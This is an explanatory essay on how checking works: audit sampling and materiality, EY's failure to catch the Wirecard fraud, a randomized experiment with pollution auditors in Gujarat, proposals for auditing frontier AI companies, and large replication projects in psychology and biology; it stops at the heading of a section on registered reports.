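*Inherent risk* is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone considers the controls. *Control risk* is the chance that the controls fail to prevent or catch such a misstatement, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's tests fail to find it. Auditors choose the audit risk they are willing to accept, estimate the first two risks on the right, and work out how thorough their own tests must be. For example:

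5% = 100% × 50% × 10%

Here the auditor assumes maximum inherent risk and expects the controls to catch half of all material misstatements. The tests are then allowed to miss up to 10% of those that remain. If the controls caught none, the tests would be allowed to miss only 5%.

AS 2315 then divides detection risk between two kinds of tests, broad comparisons, such as this year's sales against last year's, and detailed checks on individual records. If the comparisons would miss a material misstatement 30% of the time, the detailed checks in this example can miss it up to 33% of the time, because 50% × 30% × 33% is still about 5%.

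The chance that a clean opinion is wrong is higher than 5%. Of 100 companies like the one in the example, 50 reach the auditor with a material misstatement, and the auditor misses five. If the auditor also passes the 50 sound companies, five of the 55 clean opinions are wrong, or 9%. In practice the figure should be lower than 9%, since an inherent risk of 100% is a deliberately cautious assumption. In the formula for accepted claims, inherent risk times control risk is 1 − p, the share of claims that are false, and detection risk is f, the rate at which the checker accepts false claims.

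The PCAOB doesn't present the model as a complete formula. The estimates of inherent and control risk are judgments, and multiplying the risks is safe only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier failures have occurred. A forged delivery note that gets past the company's controls is more likely than an ordinary mistake to get past the auditor as well. An auditor who treats the two failures as independent will underestimate the risk.

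### Sixty payments

To estimate control risk, the auditor tests whether employees follow the controls. In an example from the PCAOB standard AS 2315, the auditor can tolerate failures in up to 5% of cases. The auditor examines 60 items, such as payments that a manager should have approved, and finds no failures. The auditor may then conclude that there is an acceptably low risk that the true failure rate is above 5%.

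If exactly 5% of payments lacked approval, each payment picked at random would have a 95% chance of having approval. The chance that all 60 sampled payments had approval would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely.

If two of the 60 payments lack approval, the result is much less reassuring, even though the sample's failure rate is only 3.3%. If the true rate were 5%, about 42% of samples would contain two failures or fewer. Under AS 2315, the auditor may therefore conclude that the risk is too high. Missing approvals don't show that the accounts are wrong, because a payment without a signature may still be correct, so the auditor has to test the amounts as well.

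### Sixty dollars

For amounts, auditors can use *monetary-unit sampling*, which treats every dollar in an account as a separate item. The auditor picks dollars at random and examines the invoice that each one belongs to. Suppose customers owe the manufacturer $10 million, according to its records, and the tolerable misstatement is $500,000. For 95% confidence the auditor uses a factor of 3:

sample size = $10,000,000 × 3 / $500,000 = 60

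The factor comes from the same arithmetic as the 60 payments. If a share m of the dollars is false, the chance that n random dollars include no false ones is (1 − m)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵐⁿ when m is small. This chance falls to about 5% when m × n = 3. Here $500,000 is 5% of the account, so n is 60, and the exact chance of missing every false dollar is again 4.6%.

Auditors often space the selected dollars evenly. Dividing $10 million by 60 gives an interval of $166,667. A computer picks a random starting point within the first interval, say dollar number 50,000, and takes every 166,667th dollar after that. Suppose the first three invoices on the list are for $30,000, $45,000 and $200,000. The second invoice contains dollars 30,001 to 75,000, so the auditor examines it. The next selected dollar, number 216,667, belongs to the third invoice, so the auditor examines that one too, but not the first.

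The $200,000 invoice would have been in the sample wherever the computer started, because it is larger than the gap between selected dollars. An invoice for $1,000 has a 0.6% chance of selection. The method therefore always picks the largest items and favors items where an overstatement could be large. AS 2315 also tells auditors to examine individually any item whose error could reach the tolerable misstatement by itself. Examining these items can cover much of an account's value. In one example in IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish version of ISA 530, 20% of the items hold 90% of the value.

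IAASA warns that an evenly spaced sample may keep landing on the same kind of item if the records have a pattern that matches the interval. The guarantee also depends on the company being unable to predict which dollars the auditor will pick.

Sample size hardly depends on how many items there are. For a company with $10 billion in customer debts and a tolerable misstatement of $500 million, the auditor would also need to sample 60 dollars, because the tolerable share is still 5%. If the tolerable misstatement stayed at $500,000, the auditor would need to sample 60,000.

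### What one error implies about the rest

An auditor who finds errors in a sample has to correct them and also estimate the total error in the set the sample came from. AS 2315 describes an auditor who checks every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 among those 50 items. The auditor multiplies by 20 and estimates that the whole list is overstated by $60,000.

In a monetary-unit sample, a small error can imply a much larger one in the whole account. Suppose one of the 60 selected dollars belongs to a $1,000 invoice that should have been for $600. The error is 40% of the invoice's recorded amount, and each selected dollar represents $166,667 of the account, so the estimated error in the account is 40% of $166,667, or about $66,667. This is well below the $500,000 limit, but the auditor also has to allow for the chance that the sample understates the error.

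Even if managers say an error was a one-off, ISA 530 allows the auditor to leave it out of the projection only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has shown with high certainty that the error is not representative. The standard also requires the auditor to treat a selected item as a misstatement if its documents are lost and the auditor can't check it another way.

A mathematics referee who finds a gap usually asks the author to fill it. An auditor who finds a false invoice has to ask how many others there are. If the errors come from the same branch, product or month, the auditor can check every item with that feature.

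A sample can also make sound accounts look wrong, which AS 2315 calls *incorrect rejection*. It calls the opposite error, accepting accounts that are materially misstated, *incorrect acceptance*. Auditors worry less about incorrect rejection because it leads to more tests, which normally show that the accounts were right. Incorrect acceptance leads to no further tests, so nothing in the audit corrects it.

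This arithmetic doesn't cover mistakes in the checking itself, which auditors call *nonsampling risk*. An auditor can examine a false invoice without noticing anything wrong, or choose a test that can't detect the error. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts on a list won't reveal debts that the company left off it. To find bills that the company failed to record, the auditor can look at payments it made after the end of the year. According to AS 2315, good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible, but that is a lot to assume when somebody is committing fraud.

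### Small errors that matter

*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, considers a company that had overstated its profit by 4%. The company's managers and auditor had concluded that the error was immaterial because it was below 5%. The staff accepted 5% as a rule of thumb for a first look, but wrote that relying on it alone had no basis in law or in the accounting literature.

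A small misstatement can be material because of what it hides. It may make a loss look like a profit, conceal an illegal payment or let managers collect a bonus. Suppose a bank can demand early repayment of a loan if a company's annual profit falls below $10 million. The true profit is $9.98 million, but the company reports $10.01 million. The error is 0.3% of profit, but it hides the bank's right to call in the loan.

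Two errors can also cancel out in the total and still mislead. If a company overstates its sales and its expenses by the same large amount, its profit is correct, but investors think it sells more than it does. The SEC staff therefore want auditors to consider each misstatement separately as well as in total. They also warn against assuming that a small deliberate misstatement is immaterial, since managers who bother to change a figure presumably think investors will care about it.

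Although the bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a formal rule, experts who discussed it 25 years after its release saw no need to change it, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024).

Monetary-unit sampling can miss these errors because it is unlikely to select a small invoice, even one that records a bribe. The PCAOB's standard on materiality, AS 2105, says it is usually not practical to design tests for misstatements that matter only because of their nature, and ISA 320 says something similar. Auditors are supposed to watch for such errors and take them seriously when they find them. But the 95% confidence applies to the total amount of error, so a clean sample gives much less assurance that there are no small but important errors.

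### Why this does not work for an ordinary proof

Suppose the manufacturer's $10 million consists of 10,000 invoices for $1,000 each, and one of them is false. An auditor who samples 60 invoices has a 0.6% chance of finding it. Missing it does not matter unless it hides something important, because the accounts are wrong by only one part in 10,000.

Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and a referee checks 60 at random. The referee has a 0.6% chance of finding the wrong step, and that one error can void the theorem. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the referee would have to check 9,500 steps, so sampling would save little work.

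If all 60 sampled steps are correct, the referee can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the proof's 10,000 steps, or 500 steps, are wrong. Accounts with a 5% error rate might still be acceptable, but that level of assurance is not enough to accept a proof.

Sampling is better at exposing bad proofs than at certifying good ones. If 5% of the steps are wrong, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Even one error suggests there may be more than a hundred others. A spot check can therefore show that an author is careless, which could reasonably be enough for a referee to send the paper back, but it can't establish that a careful author has made no mistakes.

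Proofs contain errors that make no difference to the result, such as the hundreds of small ones that Flyspeck corrected. Mathematicians apply something like materiality when they distinguish a gap that anyone could fill from one that invalidates the argument. But a proof has nothing like the amount on an invoice to help a checker judge how much an error matters. To know whether a wrong sign in a routine lemma is harmless or fatal, a referee has to understand how the rest of the argument uses the lemma.

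Referees check the hard or suspicious steps instead of choosing at random, much as auditors pick out the largest invoices. This finds more errors than random sampling would, but it supports no conclusion about the steps they skipped. Likewise, under auditing standards, a sample supports a conclusion about the whole account only if every item had a chance of being selected.

### Rewriting a proof so that sampling works

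Sampling can work if the prover first rewrites the proof so that any error spreads throughout the text. The result is a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP. The PCP theorem, proved in 1992, shows that a prover can do this for any formal proof. The checker then reads a few randomly chosen bits, the same number however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no proof of the permitted length, anything the prover writes fails at least half the time, so ten independent checks would let it through less than once in a thousand attempts. As a simplified example of how an error can spread, suppose 10,000 numbers record the steps of a proof. The prover finds a polynomial of degree at most 9,999 that passes through all of them and writes a table of its values at a million points. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than 9,999 points, so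 changing one of the original numbers changes about 99% of the table. The checker has no correct table for comparison, so it tests whether the values it reads fit together as they would in a valid proof.

Rewriting a proof so that a checker can read only parts of it requires a formal proof to begin with, because the rewriting needs fixed rules for what counts as a valid step. The prover also has to produce a longer text and commit to it before learning which parts the checker will read. Otherwise it could make up those parts to pass the check. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what was asked.

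Probabilistically checkable proofs have to be built from formal proofs, so they can't help a referee with forty pages of prose. Anyone who has a formal proof can usually run a proof checker's kernel on all of it, which is simpler than sampling. Sampling would become more useful if formal proofs grew too large for the people relying on them to check in full.

### Which AI outputs can be sampled

An auditor's methods work on some AI outputs because, like accounts, they consist of many separate items, and a mistake in one item does limited harm. For example, a museum might use an AI system to transcribe 200,000 old catalog cards. A wrong date on one card doesn't make the next card wrong. If the staff check 60 cards at random and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the cards contain one. If 5% is too high, they can check 300 cards, and finding no mistakes would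 lower the limit to about 1%.

Other outputs are more like proofs, because a single error can invalidate them. One faulty line in a computer program can let an attacker in. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got through Lean's kernel because of one missing check, and a reviewer who read 60 random lines of the kernel would probably have missed the flaw. An early mistake in a long chain of reasoning can also make everything after it worthless, whether the chain leads to a medical diagnosis or to the conclusion that a reactor design is safe.

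Whether sampling is enough to check an output may depend on the question. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts consists of separate items, so mathematicians could check a random 60. If all 60 were correct, they could conclude that most of the release was probably sound, which would help them decide whether the rest deserved their time. It wouldn't justify using a particular theorem from an unchecked manuscript, because that manuscript could be one of the incorrect ones.

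People can sometimes make a small audit sample useful by limiting in advance how much harm any one decision can do. Suppose a shop lets an AI system decide 100,000 refund requests. If the system can pay any amount, one bad decision could cause a huge loss, and a random sample would probably miss it. If the shop caps each refund at $50, 5,000 wrong refunds cost at most $250,000. A random sample of 60 decisions with no errors then gives the shop about 95% confidence that its losses are below that figure.

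Where a cap is impossible, it may help to separate the dangerous items from the rest. A hospital that uses AI to translate thousands of patient leaflets could have a pharmacist check every dose and sample the remaining text, much as auditors examine the largest items individually. This works because doses are easy to find. Dangerous lines in a program are harder to find because they may look routine.

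Even for suitable outputs, sampling reduces the number of items that people have to check, but not the difficulty of judging each one. Suppose 5% of an AI system's answers are wrong and checkers recognize a wrong answer only half the time. The chance that 60 checks reveal no errors is then 22%, compared with 4.6% if checkers recognized every wrong answer. If their lapses are random, they can compensate by checking about 120 answers. But if they never recognize a certain type of mistake, they could check every answer and still miss it.

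## Who pays the auditor and who finds fraud

Sampling protects investors only if an auditor who finds a serious problem reports it. The company under audit normally chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor who writes a damaging report can lose a client. Mathematics referees don't face this conflict, because the journal chooses them and they work for free.

The conflict of interest can affect even an honest auditor. Evidence is often ambiguous, and it is easier to accept a manager's explanation than to delay the accounts of a client who pays every year. The pressure grows if the audit firm also sells the client other services. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

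Auditors have an incentive to please the clients who pay them, but they also have a reputation to protect, since investors won't value the opinion of a firm known for passing false accounts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts, and its auditor, Andersen, collapsed within a year. Which incentive is stronger is an empirical question.

### The missing money at Wirecard

EY, one of the four largest audit firms, gave the German payments company Wirecard clean opinions for a decade. Wirecard said that partner companies processed payments for it in countries where it had no license, and that the proceeds went into escrow accounts run by a trustee. By June 2020 these accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion. The money did not exist, and Wirecard filed for insolvency.

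EY had come close to finding this out four years earlier. According to The Irish Times (2023), EY wrote to the trustee, Citadelle Corporate Services in Singapore, in February and March 2016 to confirm the balances of about €150 million recorded in Wirecard's accounts. A Citadelle director replied that the firm had held no Wirecard money at the end of 2015. EY asked Wirecard to clarify, and Wirecard's head of accounting answered that the trustee had meant only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. Citadelle sent one the same day, saying it did hold the €150 million.

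The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not check with OCBC, the Singapore bank where the accounts supposedly were. EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. OCBC later said that neither the trustee nor Wirecard had ever had an escrow account there, according to Fortune (2020). Oliver Bellenhaus, a Wirecard executive, has since testified that he forged bank statements, which Citadelle passed on to EY.

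EY argued that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee, but an account holder can normally permit a bank to answer an auditor. Even if that had been impossible, EY still had a written denial from the trustee it was relying on. EY also argued that even a very thorough audit may miss an elaborate fraud. That is fair in general but weak here, because a single truthful answer from OCBC would have exposed the fraud.

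EY's failures went beyond one unsent letter. Martin Wambach, whom the German parliament appointed to investigate, went through EY's working papers and 40,000 emails. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* reports that he found EY had missed signs of fraud in the audits for 2014 to 2016 and had relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions. In the 2018 audit, EY seems to have confirmed the revenue from Asia only indirectly, through letters from the trustee and the partner companies. More such letters would not have helped, because they came from the people whose claims EY was supposed to check.

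Outsiders did most to expose the fraud. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had questioned the accounts for years. Investors also sent EY detailed complaints, which it seemed to ignore, according to PYMNTS's *EY Accused Of Missing Alleged Wirecard Fraud*. Pav Gill, a former lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, gave documents to the Financial Times, which began publishing its findings in January 2019. Wirecard eventually hired another audit firm, KPMG, for a special audit, but KPMG could not get original documents from the banks. By then Wirecard claimed to have moved the money to the Philippines. In June 2020 the Philippine banks told EY that the paperwork it had seen was spurious.

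EY earned nearly €10 million from these audits over ten years. That doesn't prove the fees caused the failure, since an auditor with no financial interest could also have been careless.

The consequences have come slowly. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies. In October 2026 Germany's highest civil court ruled that investors could not pursue EY through a collective test case, and their lawyers now plan to resume individual lawsuits, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). Munich's criminal court plans to give its verdict on Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, on January 14, 2027, as Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports.

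### An experiment with pollution auditors

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether payment makes auditors lenient by changing the payment and comparing the results. They worked in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

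The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made several changes at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool. The fee was fixed in advance and high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then repeated the readings at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

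The usual system was largely corrupt. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest about the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

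Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. In the formula for accepted claims, the reform lowered f, the rate at which auditors accepted false claims, and raised p, because more plants that claimed to comply really did.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Random assignment stopped plants from picking lenient auditors, and central payment stopped them from punishing strict ones. The higher fee covered the cost of honest work, and the repeat visits made lying risky. If the repeat visits caused most of the improvement, a regulator could leave payment alone and just check auditors' work, but that would disappoint if central payment was the main cause. The accuracy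 bonus started later than the other changes, but by then auditors had a year's experience of the new system, so comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect.

### The reforms after Enron

After Enron, the United States relied mainly on inspecting auditors. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and other auditors of listed companies at least every three years. Until then, audit firms had mostly reviewed one another. The act also barred audit firms from selling the companies they audit many consulting services, such as bookkeeping and financial software design. The partner in charge of an audit has to hand it over after five years, but the firm can keep the client.

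The act moved the choice of auditor from the managers to a committee of independent directors, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. No regulator assigns auditors at random or pays them from a central pool, as was done in Gujarat.

Wirecard, which was subject to German rules, shows a weakness of rotating audit partners. Five different EY partners signed its accounts in five years, but a new partner helps only if they ask for new evidence instead of accepting what satisfied the last one. An inspector who reads the audit file could notice that nobody had written to the bank, but only if the inspector picks that audit.

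### How often inspectors find deficient audits

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion. In the 2025 inspection results, published on August 13, 2026, the combined rate for the four largest firms was 8%, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. Flook (2026) gives the individual rates as 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

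*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, doubts that audits improved so quickly. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, and the post estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that luck explains the latest drop. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, so the board may have removed some before publication, though the post acknowledges that this is speculation.

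Inspectors still faulted about a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they were not lenient with every firm. They could still have favored the largest and most influential firms, which is the suspicion raised in the post. The odds of 1 in 14,000 rule out luck but not other explanations. If inspectors picked easier audits in 2025, the rate could have fallen without better work or political pressure.

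British inspectors use a different scale. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers 116 audits. Inspectors rated 79% of them as good or needing only limited improvements, the same share as the year before. The figure was 83% at the six largest firms and 46% at the others. Three audits needed significant improvements, down from ten a year earlier.

Both regulators favor audits that look risky or important instead of sampling at random, so their rates may overstate how common poor work is. This year the FRC also examined some lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality, which suggests the bias there is small.

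A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. An auditor can skip a test on accounts that happen to be accurate. Inspectors therefore measure how well auditors did their work, which is related to f but not the same. To estimate f, someone would need accounts known to be false and a count of how many of them auditors passed.

### How fraud comes to light

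Auditors rarely find fraud first. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors uncovered 15%, managers' reviews another 13%, and external auditors no more than 3%.

That figure makes external auditors look worse than they are. The median loss was $104,000, which is well below materiality at many companies, so auditors wouldn't necessarily look for a fraud that size. The frauds that external auditors did find had a median loss of more than $300,000. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud an external audit is best placed to catch. The survey also leaves out undiscovered frauds and frauds that people never attempted because they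 expected an audit.

Tips can reveal fraud that an audit misses. An employee may know that a document is forged even if it convinces the auditor. At Wirecard, an insider's documents helped to expose a fraud that several annual audits had not caught. But a tip helps only if someone acts on it, and EY, Wirecard's auditor, had also received warnings.

### Proposals to audit AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that leading AI developers face audits like those of listed companies, with independent auditors testing their claims about safety and security. The auditors would see confidential material, such as training records and the inner workings of models, and would interview staff. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before its developer releases it. Such an audit would give outsiders a reason to believe, for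 example, that a promised safeguard exists and works, but it would not show that any particular answer from a model is correct.

Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

- At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess a particular system.
- At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
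- At levels 3 and 4, they take still less for granted. At level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

EY's check of Wirecard's cash was near the bottom of this scale, but catching the fraud required a check near the top. A financial auditor who distrusts a client can write to its bank, while an AI auditor has fewer outsiders to ask. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing power a developer bought, but usually only the developer has the training records and internal test results.

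The way auditors are paid is an obvious objection to AI audits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, contracts to include standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and people to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but don't settle on one in their main recommendations. Until someone does settle on one, AI audits could have the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat audits before the reform.

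SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI developers, and certification would have given a developer a defense in some lawsuits. This arrangement could make the incentives worse, because developers have a reason to pick a lenient certifier if they can choose their own.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits could turn into box-ticking and that there are too few qualified auditors. A company may change its models so often that an audit's conclusion becomes misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to monitor systems continuously and let old findings expire. Their safeguards can also conflict. Many people who know enough to audit a leading AI company have worked at one, so a waiting period would make auditors more independent but also scarcer.

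AI audits also lack an agreed materiality threshold, comparable to 5% of profit in financial audits, for risks such as a model helping someone build a weapon.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. The PCAOB's recent history shows that such a body can weaken. It brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and the penalties fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Its chair was forced out in July 2025.

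AI companies could follow the Gujarat reform by paying into a common fund, which an independent body would use to hire auditors and assign them at random. A second team could then repeat a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model. This would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors. There are only a few leading AI companies and few people qualified to examine them, so the independent body might have few auditors to choose from, and the second team might be former colleagues of the first.

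## Replication and registered reports

An auditor who doubts a cash balance can write to the bank, but a reader who doubts an experiment can usually ask only the people who ran it. Suppose psychologists report that 60 students who took a short nap remembered more words than 60 students who stayed awake. A careful reader might notice an arithmetic error or an unfair memory test, but couldn't tell from the paper whether the nappers just happened to have better memories. Unlike a proof, which contains its own evidence, an experimental paper only describes what happened in a laboratory. To find out whether it would happen again, someone has to repeat the study with new data, which scientists call *replication*.

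### Re-running an analysis and repeating a study

Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* distinguishes replication from two easier checks. A finding is *reproducible* if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result, and *robust* if other analyses of those data agree with it. A colleague could check whether the nap study is reproducible by recalculating the averages from the psychologists' spreadsheet, and whether it is robust by leaving out students who had slept badly the night before. To replicate it, the colleague would have to recruit new students.

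SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, made all three checks on research in the social and behavioral sciences. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 and could get the original authors' data for only about 24%. For some other papers, they rebuilt the dataset from its original sources. According to the version published in *Nature*, they tested 143 papers and got exactly the original numbers for 53.6% and at least roughly the same numbers for 73.5%.

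In the accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly, success depended heavily on what the authors had shared. Miske and colleagues exactly reproduced 75% of papers when they had both data and code, 43% when they had only the data, and 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset. Some of the failures may be the checkers' own mistakes, because a written description of an analysis often leaves out details that the code would show.

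In economics and political science, other researchers tried different analyses of the original data. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026) reports that 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and pointed in the same direction.

None of this can reveal an unlucky sample. If the nappers happened to have better memories to begin with, the spreadsheet will give the same misleading answer every time.

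### How journals fill up with false findings

Most of these studies use a test of statistical significance. By the usual standard, a result is *significant* if a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. A researcher who tests a false hypothesis once, in one way, therefore gets a significant result about one time in twenty.

The false alarm rate rises if researchers can choose an analysis after seeing the data. The psychologists could test memory after an hour or after a day, use faces as well as words, or look only at the women. With five independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With twenty tests, it is 64%. Real analyses overlap, so the increase is usually smaller, but readers may never learn how many analyses the researchers tried.

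Flexible analysis can greatly reduce the share of significant findings that are true. Suppose one tested hypothesis in ten is true, and studies have 80% *power*, meaning they detect a real effect 80% of the time. By the formula for accepted claims, 64% of significant findings are then true. If flexible analysis raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 23%, that share falls to about a third, even if it also lets researchers detect every real effect.

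Selective reporting can have the same effect without anyone adjusting an analysis. If twenty teams test a useless memory drug, about one of them will get a significant result by luck. If only that team publishes, readers see its success and none of the failures.

Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, trace the problem to conflicting demands on scientists. Their teachers tell them to follow the data without trying to influence the answer, but prestigious journals and funders reward a steady supply of clear, new, positive findings. Some researchers reconcile these demands by rewriting their hypothesis to fit the results, which critics call HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known").

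Incomplete reporting is common. When researchers compared a set of psychology papers with the questionnaires used in the studies, they found that about 40% of the studies did not fully report their experimental conditions and about 70% left out at least one outcome. Reported effects were about twice as large as unreported ones.

### Three large replication projects

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported the first large test of replication in psychology. The collaboration's 270 members replicated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three journals. Each team asked the original authors for their materials, invited them to comment on the plan, and registered the plan publicly before running the study.

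The replications had an average power of 92% to detect an effect as large as the original. If the 97 positive findings had all been real and as large as reported, about 89 should have been significant again. Only 35 (36%) were. The average effect fell from 0.40 to 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Half of the findings in cognitive psychology held up, compared with a quarter in social psychology.

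The teams picked studies from a list and often skipped those that needed monkeys or brain scanners, so the results provide little evidence about expensive research.

SCORE covered more fields. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers. They again used original materials where possible and followed plans that other researchers had reviewed. They obtained a significant result in the original direction for 49% of the papers. The median effect size was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

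Tyner and colleagues found a significant effect in the opposite direction for almost 10% of the papers. Luck alone would produce this in only about 2.5% of papers, even if every original finding were false. Some of these effects probably depend on circumstances that differed between the original study and the replication.

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative set out to repeat 60 laboratory biology experiments that Brazilian scientists had published between 1998 and 2017. Each experiment used one of three common methods: measuring how many cells survive a treatment, measuring gene activity, or testing anxiety in rodents with a maze. Three laboratories were supposed to repeat each experiment from a written protocol, without knowing which paper it came from or what the authors had found.

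The laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications. A committee that had not seen the results then excluded 53 of these replications, mostly because a laboratory had departed from the protocol, used too few samples or counted its samples wrongly. The remaining 90 covered 45 experiments, and for nine of these (20%), the combined result was significant in the same direction as the original. The median difference between treated and untreated groups was 80% in the original papers and 8% in the replications.

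Part of this low rate comes from the replications themselves. Measurements varied more than the organizers had expected from the original papers, so many replications had less statistical power than planned. Among the experiments with adequate power, the success rate was 26%. After releasing a first version of their results, the organizers also found errors in how they had compiled the data and had to revise 26 replications.

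### What counts as success

All three projects measured success in several ways, and the answers differ widely.

| Project | What researchers replicated | Significant in the original direction | Range across definitions of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 psychology studies | 36% | 36% to 68% |
| SCORE | 164 papers in the social and behavioral sciences | 49% | 29% to 75% |
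| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative | 45 biomedical experiments | 20% | 20% to 44% |

The same replication can succeed under one of these definitions and fail under another. Suppose a study reports an effect of 0.40, and a replication with 400 people finds 0.15. The new result is statistically significant, so the replication succeeded if significance is the test. But its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the new data reasonably well, runs from 0.05 to 0.24. That range excludes the original 0.40, so the replication failed by a test that compares effect sizes.

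Now suppose the replication has only 30 people and finds 0.20. This result is not significant, but its interval, from −0.17 to 0.52, includes 0.40. The replication fails the significance test and passes the comparison of sizes, mainly because it was too small to give a precise estimate.

The highest replication rates for the Open Science Collaboration and SCORE come from pooling the original data with the new data. Tyner and colleagues point out that this makes sense only if nobody selected the original result for being positive, and critics of journals suspect that journals do select positive results. The best choice among the other definitions depends on how people will use the finding. A doctor who wants to know how much a drug lowers blood pressure needs the size of the effect to replicate, while a theorist may only need to know that there is some effect.

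### What one failed replication shows

Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being true, and someone replicates it with 90% power and a 5% false positive rate. Out of 200 such findings, 100 are true and 100 are false. The replication succeeds for 90 of the true findings and 5 of the false ones, and fails for the other 10 true findings and 95 false ones. So after a failure, the chance that the finding is true is 10 out of 105, or about 10%. After a success, it is 90 out of 95, or about 95%.

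That calculation assumes that the real effect is as large as the original paper reported. If it is only half as large, a replication designed for 90% power has about 37% power. It then fails for 63 of the 100 true findings, and a finding that fails to replicate still has about a 40% chance of being true. Published effects tend to be too large, since a small study can reach significance only if its estimate comes out high.

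For the same reason, a replication rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the original findings were false. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* works through an example in which half of the tested effects are real, the original studies have 50% power, and everyone reports honestly. In that case, 91% of the significant findings are true, but only 58% would replicate under the Open Science Collaboration's methods. A slightly different version of the example lowers the replication rate to 45%. The Collaboration's actual rate was 36%, so chance and low power could explain much of the failure even if everyone reported honestly, but probably not all of it.

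A successful replication can mislead too. If the psychologists accidentally gave the nappers an easier list of words, a colleague who borrows their materials will repeat the mistake and get the same result. Tyner and colleagues also note that no replication is exact. They ask whether someone repeating a 2009 study that used President Obama as an example should use Obama again or the current president. The answer depends on which features of the original were essential, and researchers can disagree about that after seeing the result. A failed replication therefore often starts an argument instead of settling the matter as a counterexample to a lemma would.

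### Registered reports, stage by stage

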